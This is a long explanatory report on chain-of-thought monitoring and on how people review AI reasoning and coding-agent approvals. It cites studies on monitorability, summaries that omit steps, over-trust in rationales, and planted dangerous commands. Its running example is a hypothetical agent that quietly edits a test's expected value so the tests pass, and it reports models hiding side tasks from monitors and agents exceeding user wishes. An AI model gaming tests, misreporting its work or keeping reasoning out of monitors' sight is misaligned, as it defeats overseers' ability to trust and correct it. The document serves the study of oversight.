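OpenAI found that a monitor that could read a model's chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two of the company's large training runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might. Scores were very low on one evaluation, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is trying to please the user.

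According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, OpenAI's suite scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall. On the same measure, their own tasks scored 0.16, 0.18, 0.49 and, for coding, 0.81 when nobody had told the model to hide anything. So even if a developer quotes an accurate average for its model, that figure could be badly wrong for a particular kind of work.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", while its earlier reasoning was still available. This made the model easier to monitor, mostly because of what it wrote in its new chain of thought, as its answers to the user revealed less. An engineer who asks an agent to explain itself normally sees only the answer, so the technique would help the developer's own monitors more than it would help the engineer.

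These results strongly support reading the full chain of thought. They do not show how well people would monitor with it, because the monitor was another model, which could process every word without the boredom a human reviewer might feel.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently showed lower monitorability. Monitoring is easier when a model needs to write its reasoning down, but a long attempt at a hard problem may still be difficult to follow.

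OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats another limitation of current models as reassuring, because a model that cannot easily control what it writes while reasoning will have difficulty keeping something out. That protection could weaken if models gain more control. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model with more control over its reasoning text was harder to monitor even when nobody told it to hide anything. It tended to carry out side tasks without mentioning them, and the difference remained when comparing texts of similar length.

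### Training models to write less

Reasoning text costs money and time, so developers have an incentive to train models to write less of it. Researchers have worried that a model trained this way will drop the steps a reviewer most needs.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used three methods to train three small open models to reason more briefly. To measure faithfulness, they showed other models a question and a trained model's answer, and asked them to predict the trained model's answer to a similar question. They then checked how much the predictions improved when the other models could also read the chain of thought.

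By this measure, faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. One model predicted whether patients had diabetes. Before the training, it relied mainly on blood glucose, and its text named glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, its text still presented glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose much less closely, which a reader would not have noticed from a single trace.

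Monitorability declined less. The shortened texts still usually showed when a user's opinion or a biased remark had influenced the answer, except when training had compressed them very heavily. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while acknowledging a user's influence may take one sentence. Mentioning the edited invoice test would also take only one sentence, so pressure to be brief wouldn't necessarily remove that mention.

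An even more favourable result comes from *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, in which Luc Feron and a co-author found that rewarding small models for shorter correct answers made them more faithful on a hint test. Earlier work had found the opposite, but much of the disagreement came from how the studies defined faithfulness. The earlier work counted any mention of the hint, while Feron and the co-author counted only texts that used the hint as a reason for the answer. All of these models are far smaller than those engineers use at work, so the effect on frontier models is uncertain.

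### From the chain of thought to the screen

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its users the full chain of thought, so anyone who had read the Anthropic study could look for missing hints themselves. Developers who build on current Claude models cannot do this. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, they get at most a summary, and no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it.

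By default, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models return an empty field in place of the reasoning summary. An engineer using a coding agent built on one of these models sees a summary only if the agent's maker has turned it on. A newer option, still in testing, returns the short progress notes that some models write between actions but omits the reasoning summary.

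Customers pay for all of the reasoning, including the parts they don't see. They can roughly estimate how much is missing by comparing the number of tokens billed with the text they received, but they can't tell what the missing text contained. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several recent models might refuse to do so.

OpenAI has a similar policy, described in its guide *Reasoning models*. It does not expose the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request for models that support it. Its open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who runs them can read everything they write. Google has also shown summaries of Gemini's reasoning in place of the raw text since 2025.

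A model does not always return a reasoning summary when asked for one. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that the older o3 model sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request let it use tools. This is relevant to coding agents, which use tools constantly. The reply said that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3.

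Companies have given several reasons for withholding the full text. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse, and leaving them out lets the final answer start appearing sooner. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors can use detailed reasoning from a strong model to train their own, so a company that publishes the full text gives away some of what it paid to develop.

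There is also a safety argument for keeping the text private. OpenAI says that in training it does not penalise the model for anything it writes in its chain of thought. If every customer could read the chain of thought, the company would have a reason to train out passages that looked embarrassing or alarming. The model might then stop writing them but behave the same way, and the company's monitors would lose the warning. Withholding the text from engineers may keep it useful to the people and programs that watch for serious misbehaviour, but it leaves the engineers dependent on them.

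### What summaries leave out

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders have had little opportunity to check. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) includes a small comparison in which the displayed summaries from Claude models were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning.

The paper examined 18 mathematical problems solved by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of the changes it describes are subtle. In one case, the model half-remembered a value, put a question mark after it and then calculated the correct one. The summary stated the half-remembered value as fact, two sentences before the correct result. In another, the model stated the answer first and then said it would verify it. The summary left out the remark about verifying, so the calculation looked like the source of the answer. One GPT summary covered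 only the last part of the reasoning, about how to format the reply, and contained no mathematics.

The comparison covers too few traces, all from mathematics, to show how often this happens. There appears to be no larger published comparison, and none that measures how often summaries of a coding agent's work omit a step that a reviewer would need. The evidence does not support a claim that summaries are generally safe to rely on or generally misleading.

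There is more evidence on what readers miss when they see no reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer that a user would see. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

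Young found hint-related words in the reasoning but not in the answer in 94.7% of cases for one model and 19.6% for another. The rate also depended on the type of hint. When a model followed a professor's opinion, it usually mentioned the professor in its answer as well as its reasoning. It was much less likely to mention in its answer a hint that came from material it was not supposed to have.

These percentages are rough. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. Even so, the gap between reasoning and answer is large enough to suggest that someone who sees only the final message misses a good deal of what the model wrote.

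### The altered test, stage by stage

In the invoicing example, the agent may take a long time to find the source of the rounding error because it has to follow an order through several files. Its chain of thought will probably describe that search in detail. Changing the expected total takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write about it, even though this is the step the engineer most needs to know about.

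The agent has to issue a command to change the file, so a monitor that can see its actions will have a record of the edit. But the reason for the edit can be missing from the chain of thought. For example, if the engineer's request said that the tests had to pass before lunch, this might have made the agent more willing to change the test. The chain of thought might still give only a technical justification, as it often did when a passing remark changed a model's choice of flight.

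Suppose the agent does write about the edit: "Maybe the new total is right? I can't find the rounding rule. I'll change the test to 20.00." A summary a fifth as long might leave this out and report only that the agent fixed the rounding and ran the tests. Or it might mention the edit but omit the doubt: "I'm updating the test to the correct total." The second summary could do more harm, because an engineer looking for changed tests will find the edit but will also read that the new total is correct, which the engineer should have questioned.

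If the coding agent's maker keeps the default setting, the engineer will see neither version, only the agent's closing message that all tests pass.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chain of thought mentions an edit like this in 80 of every 100 cases, and that the summary keeps the mention in 50 of those 80. Even an engineer who reads every summary perfectly will then learn of only 50 of the 100 edits. In the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, d, the chance of finding the fault, could therefore be at most 0.5 for reading summaries, but close to 1 for reading the list of changed lines.

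### Who can read which version

Several groups review the same model's work, but they do not work from the same text.

| Reader | What they can usually read | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer using a coding agent | The closing message and the changed code, plus a summary or progress notes if the agent's maker shows them | The raw chain of thought of closed models such as Claude |
| Business customer building on the model | Anthropic: a summary on request, nothing by default on recent models. OpenAI: a summary on request, for models that support it | The raw chain of thought, unless the customer runs an open-weight model |
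| Developer's AI monitors and staff | The full chain of thought and the agent's actions, where the company gives them access | Whatever the model never wrote down |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to provide, and otherwise the same text as a business customer | Often the raw chain of thought |

Only the developer can avoid losing information to summarising. How well its monitors and staff use that advantage is a separate question, as is what engineers do with the little information they receive.

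The position of outside evaluators is the least settled. Asa Cooper Stickland, who tested the effect of irrelevant details with Duzan, works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. They could read the full reasoning of four of the seven models they tested, but for the three Claude 4.5 models they got only the summaries that any customer would get. OpenAI faced a similar limit when it compared its own models with those of other companies, so it used other companies' models that gave access to the full chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

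This makes the Claude 4.5 results hard to interpret. When the task was to choose between everyday options, the monitor rarely found the irrelevant detail in the text from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude may not have written about the detail, or the summarising model may have cut it. If it was cut, Anthropic could fix this by giving evaluators the full text, but more access would not help if the problem is in how Claude reasons.

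## What people do with the reasoning they are shown

A mention of an edited test in the displayed reasoning helps only if the engineer takes it in. Several experiments published since 2025 have measured how readers use AI reasoning. Most of the readers were members of the public working on logic problems, arithmetic or hiring decisions rather than code. In general, seeing the reasoning made them more willing to accept the AI's answer, even when they had grounds to doubt it. They caught many of the false statements that researchers had planted but often missed gaps in the reasoning.

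### Ten logic problems

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI model at least once per problem and could ask it further questions before answering. Without telling participants, the researchers had picked problems on which the model was right five times out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would score five.

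One group saw only the model's answer. A second saw the answer with a short summary of the model's reasoning. The third saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

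The first two groups offer the cleanest comparison because both used GPT-5. The summaries did not help people solve the problems. With nearly 190 people in each group, a benefit of more than about a quarter of a problem is unlikely. People who read the summaries still trusted the AI slightly more.

The full trace appears to have done harm, but the experiment cannot show that the trace itself was responsible. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so the researchers used the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for this group. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have written differently and made different kinds of mistakes. This group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues doubt that the button explains the low score, because they had expected it to encourage people to think for themselves.

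All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. No format made people better at telling which of their answers were right. Participants who said they planned and monitored their thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Asking people whether they read carefully may therefore be a poor way to choose reviewers.

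Participants also described how they used the AI. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took its answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning, while 29% of the summary group did so. About one in ten found the full trace a burden, and some asked the model for a shorter version.

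### Reasoning as a reason to agree

Extra trust would do little harm if people dropped it whenever they had reason to doubt the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* by giving people information the AI lacked. Their 752 participants decided whether to hire job candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For each candidate, they made a choice, saw a Gemini model's recommendation and could then change their choice.

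For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

In this second half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a longer version. Participants who saw no reasoning also gained more from the extra rating. Their accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points between the two halves, while accuracy rose by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with the longer version.

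Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people rely less on their own knowledge. The effect is small, and may be partly due to the higher starting accuracy of the groups shown reasoning. Reasoning had slightly raised their accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good policy.

Engineers often know things their agent does not. Suppose the finance team told an engineer last week that invoice totals must match the bank's records to the cent. That gives the engineer, but not the agent, a reason to question the new total of 20.00. If the hiring result carries over, a page of plausible reasoning about rounding would make the engineer a little less likely to use that knowledge. Shortening the reasoning might not help, since the brief and long versions had about the same effect.

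Confident wording also makes people more likely to agree. In an experiment reported in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each judged six AI answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. They accepted 94% of the answers that came with a sound rationale and 86% of those that came with a flawed one. Accepting an answer with a flawed rationale could still be correct. In the published example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but reaches the right answer. Still, the result suggests that a false statement in the reasoning seldom changes a decision when the answer looks right.

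A single sentence about confidence made at least as much difference. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a statement of confidence, and 84% when it ended with an expression of doubt. Whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

A summary that drops the agent's doubt about the rounding rule would therefore remove a cue that readers do use.

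### Screening proposals with an AI's advice

The experiment closest to a queue of approvals took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) describes how 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions under a heavy mental load. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were non-experts. Some worked without AI, some received only a recommendation from GPT-4, and others received the recommendation with a written rationale.

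In a conference version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that AI recommendations led to better screening than no help, whether or not they came with rationales. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only recommendations.

The newest version of the study is less favourable to rationales. It found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they rejected more of the proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Agents nearly always argue for approval in their summaries, and the study provides little evidence about whether rationales are as persuasive when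 they favour approval.

An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), separated subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, from objective ones. Rationales raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but made no difference on objective ones, where evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice overruled it more often. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern.

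Expertise gave more protection in the skin-condition study by Xu and colleagues, probably because physicians have more to test a rationale against than experts judging whether a young project is promising.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that narrative explanations made people rely more on an AI's correct and incorrect predictions alike, according to an abstract on the research site Science to Startup.

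People may also avoid reading reasoning that could make them hesitate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial.

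An engineer who wants to finish a change before lunch has a similar motive not to open a trace, although finding an edited test is less uncomfortable than finding discrimination.

### Gaps are harder to notice than false statements

A participant in Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment wrote that seeing the reasoning shows "if the answer it provided is hiding any context". Reasoning can show this only if it is complete, and readers are not good at noticing when it isn't.

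Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its chain of reasoning. The researchers had checked the original chains for faults. They left some unchanged, removed a premise or step from others, and added either a contradiction or an invented detail to the rest. Then they asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

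Among participants shown a chain of reasoning that contained a contradiction, 69.0% reported an error, compared with 66.3% for invented details and 39.4% for omissions. Of those shown an unchanged chain, 15.5% also reported an error. Omissions therefore raised the rate by about 24 percentage points, while each of the other two faults raised it by more than 50.

The wording of the question may have lowered the figure for omissions. A missing premise is not obviously a "factual or logical error", so someone who noticed the gap could still have answered no. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

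In other respects the task was easier than an engineer's. The researchers asked participants directly about errors, and participants could compare the reasoning with the picture and the description. An engineer who reads that all tests pass has nothing on the screen to compare that with unless they open the list of changed lines.

Participants also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82. People who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for unchanged chains, while those who reported the error gave 1.99.

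These figures are consistent with people not looking hard at the reasoning behind a verdict they like. They are equally consistent with people disagreeing with a verdict because they found an error in the reasoning, and participants answered the question about errors first. An engineer who wants to finish a job is already inclined to agree with a verdict that lets them finish it.

As in the fact-checking study, tone mattered. About half of participants (50.4%) reported an error when the wording was hedged, compared with 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include people who saw unchanged reasoning chains, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The researchers found that the effect was largest for omissions.

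AI models had the same weakness. Six models that checked the chains caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Their results depended heavily on the instructions. In one comparison, a model caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error to look for, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the catch rate to 90% but produced false alarms on half of the sound chains. Park and colleagues did not test whether a more specific question would also help people.

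### Telling which step led to which

A reader can also misunderstand a trace that has no gaps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates reasoning that two open-weight models had written while solving school arithmetic problems. In each of 50 questions, the researchers marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence that had affected the target. The researchers had found the correct answer by removing each of the four in turn and letting the model continue. Removing one of them changed what the model wrote in place of the target, and removing any of the others did not.

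Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background nor more time spent on a question made a measurable difference. The most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions. Participants scored 37.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% with Qwen3-32B.

The result is less alarming for code review than it may seem, because Levy and colleagues measured whether people could predict how the text would change, and participants did not have to judge whether the arithmetic was right. In one question, the target sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gave this distance, but the model could presumably still get the number from the original problem. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence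 the model wrote something else.

An engineer can check the new invoice total without knowing which sentences in the agent's reasoning led to others, but someone investigating why the agent edited the test needs to know this. The trace might mention the lunchtime deadline on the first page and the edit on the third, and just reading it is a poor way to find out whether the deadline led to the edit.

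### When reasoning makes errors easier to find

Some ways of presenting reasoning do help readers. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check ten solutions each to school mathematics problems and point to the faulty step if there was one. The error detection rate was 73.5% for people who read the reasoning as plain text and 85.6% for those who saw an interactive graph, in which boxes held the quantities and lines showed how one led to the next. People with the graph were also faster, taking 57.9 seconds per question compared with 64.7. Two other interactive layouts gave results in between.

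Every group was shown some form of reasoning, so the experiment shows the value of a better layout, not the value of showing reasoning instead of only an answer. Missing steps were one of nine kinds of planted error, and the overall rates combine all nine.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also divided solutions to school mathematics problems into separate steps, each repeating the information needed to check it. The 80 participants found this format more useful and easier to use than plain text, but it did not help them judge the answers. Those who had it judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for plain text, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone saw two wrong answers, and 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of them, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain text.

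The most likely reason the results differ is how much work it took to check a step. Zhou and colleagues kept the content the same and made it quicker to see where a number came from, while Schröppel's format made the reasoning about three times as long as the plain text. Schröppel also used mistakes that a model had actually made, which may have been harder to spot than the errors Zhou and colleagues planted.

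*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for showing reasoning and found that ordinary step-by-step text gave the best results. Participants found the planted error in 95.5% of the faulty traces in this format and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound ones. When the trace gave a plan before the steps, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet 13 of the 50 participants named the planned format as their favourite, and 11 named the ordinary text.

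The study was small, and each participant judged one trace per format for errors, so the difference in false alarms reflects the answers of only a few people. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six formats and could compare them, which engineers normally cannot do. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, and none were omissions.

Lim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. This would account for much of the disagreement between the experiments. A school mathematics problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, and a reader can check a multiplication in seconds. Checking an argument in an LSAT problem takes nearly as much thought as solving the problem, which would explain why summaries did not raise people's scores.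 The evaluators at MIT Solve could probably check objective criteria against the proposal, and those were the criteria on which closer engagement led them to overrule the AI.

Some steps within a single trace also take more effort to check than others. If the agent reports that it changed a line in a test file, the engineer can verify this quickly when the line is one click away. But to verify a report that the company has a new rounding rule, the engineer has to find the rule. A better layout can make both checks easier, but it can't help the engineer check a step that the trace leaves out.

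### From these readers to engineers

None of these experiments combines time pressure, expert readers and omitted steps, and there appears to be no other published experiment that does.

| Experiment | Readers | Task | Omitted steps | Deadline or heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 members of the public | Logic problems | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 752 online participants | Hiring decisions | No | No |
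| Sun and colleagues | 68 online participants | Fact-checking | No | No |
| Lane and colleagues | 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts | Screening proposals | No | Heavy workload |
| Park and colleagues | 800 online workers | Moral judgements | Yes | No |
| Levy and colleagues | 80 graduates | Tracing steps in arithmetic | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 participants | School mathematics | One of nine error types | No |
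| Schröppel | 80 online participants | School mathematics | No | No |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people recruited in class | Arithmetic, facts and logic | No | No |

Several differences suggest that engineers would catch fewer faults than these participants did. In the experiments, the model was wrong on half of the LSAT problems, and nine tenths of the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' collection contained a mistake. An engineer whose agent makes one serious error in 500 changes has much less reason to look for mistakes. Most participants also judged only a few items, and in several experiments the researchers required them to say whether the reasoning was sound, whereas an engineer can approve a change without considering that question.

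Expertise could have the opposite effect, particularly for omissions. An engineer who knows the invoicing program may notice the gap in the summary because they remember that a test expects 19.99 and wonder how it can still pass when the code now produces 20.00. A member of the public reading about an unfamiliar social situation has no such expectation. The skin-condition study did not test whether physicians' knowledge helped them notice missing steps.

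The participants also had no duty to approve anything, and rejecting an answer had little consequence for them. An engineer may have to explain a rejection and wait for another attempt, or answer later for approving a faulty change. The experiments do not show which pressure is stronger.

A simple experiment could test whether incomplete summaries make engineers worse at reviewing an agent's work. Engineers would review a queue of code changes made by an agent, against a deadline, and a few of the changes would include an edited test, visible in the list of changed lines. Some engineers would get summaries that mentioned the edit, some would get summaries that left it out, and others would get no summary. If the engineers without a summary opened the list more often and caught more of the edits than those whose summaries left them out, the incomplete summaries would be making review worse,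 even though every sentence in them was true.

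## How engineers approve what coding agents propose

In a 2026 study, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's permission requests. This is the closest published equivalent to an experiment with edited tests in a queue of agent changes.

A coding agent asks for approval at two points. Before running a command that could have side effects, it may show the command in a permission prompt and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. When it finishes the work, it submits the changed code, often as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that other engineers can comment on before anyone merges them into the program. In the invoicing example, the edited test would appear in the pull request, but a permission prompt might be the engineer's only chance to stop an upload of customer records.

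### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

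Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic tried the same commands on auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier decides whether a command may run. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Simulator studies have found a similar decline in checking, but each tester here saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The early figure is more worrying because about five in six testers approved the command before they had much time to tire of the prompts. Shorter sessions would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

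The study doesn't show what the 910 testers who approved the command were thinking. Some probably clicked without reading. Others may have read the command without taking it in, or understood it and assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. That assumption was correct, but an engineer working on an employer's code could not safely make it. The testers also had no stake in the project. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they looked harder at risky or unexpected requests, although one also described clicking through repeated prompts. The planted command was both risky and unexpected, so either these habits are weaker than people believe or the testers didn't apply them to a project that wasn't theirs.

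Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The announcement calls the participants professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison calls them paid developers, so it is unclear how closely they resembled working engineers. The announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused, which matters because someone who refused everything would have caught every planted command.

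These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate for engineers at work, but they are less likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them, and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work.

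The study suggests that many people will approve a request even when the text in front of them contains the problem. The planted danger was in a single line on the screen, and a tester who read and understood that line had enough information to refuse. The study does not measure how well people review reasoning, because someone reading a reasoning summary that omits a step has less information.

### What the testers added to the classifier

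Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The rest of the table follows from those figures and the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

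The people added little to the classifier's detection mainly because they caught few commands overall. They also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that it allowed, or about 16. They refused six, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Refusing 16 would still have raised detection only to 90.5%.

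The most likely reason for the overlap is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, a mistake that a hurried person could easily make too. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

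The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. When Anthropic left in the explanations and the output of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on the test of real cases. Anthropic thinks the agent's framing may have influenced the classifier's decisions, much as written rationales swayed the evaluators at MIT Solve.

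A tester looking at a dangerous command that the classifier had already allowed had about a 0.05 chance of finding the fault (d in the earlier decision rule). A careful engineer would probably do better. Anthropic wrote in the earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

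### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate suggests that many users click without thinking, but it doesn't establish this on its own. The planted-command study is further evidence for it.

Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent handles approvals instead of the user. Most of the coding agent's actions run inside a restricted environment and need no approval. Of the few that do, the reviewing agent approves around 99%, according to OpenAI. The reviewing agent doesn't get bored, and it still has a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users.

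Suppose two engineers each answer 1,000 prompts, two of which are dangerous. One engineer refuses both dangerous commands and 28 others that would have wasted time. The other approves both dangerous commands and refuses 30 that would have wasted time. Both have an approval rate of 97%. An employer could tell them apart only by knowing which two commands were dangerous, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. Planted errors make the comparison possible because whoever planted them knows the right answers.

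An approval rate can also change for reasons unrelated to how carefully users review commands. Anthropic's earlier article reported a rate of 93%. Users may have become less attentive since then, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan is usually written in ordinary language, and the user decides whether it describes what they want. Permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day and interrupt work already under way. The difference in rejection rates suggests that users still read some of what the agent shows them, and that how closely they look depends on what they are asked and how often.

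Plans also give users more reasons to say no. A user may reject a safe plan because another design would be neater. The 39% therefore doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, or one the plan left out. Researchers could test this by planting such steps.

Other records show that users often object when the work is not what they wanted. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive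 commands.

Engineers may therefore be good at noticing that an agent has done something other than what they asked for, but much worse at noticing harm done along the way. An engineer reviewing this way would miss the altered invoice test, because the tests pass as the engineer wanted.

### Prompts that nobody sees

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still receive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost anything, for instance by allowing every Python program. At some point, 62% of users had turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

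Users turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

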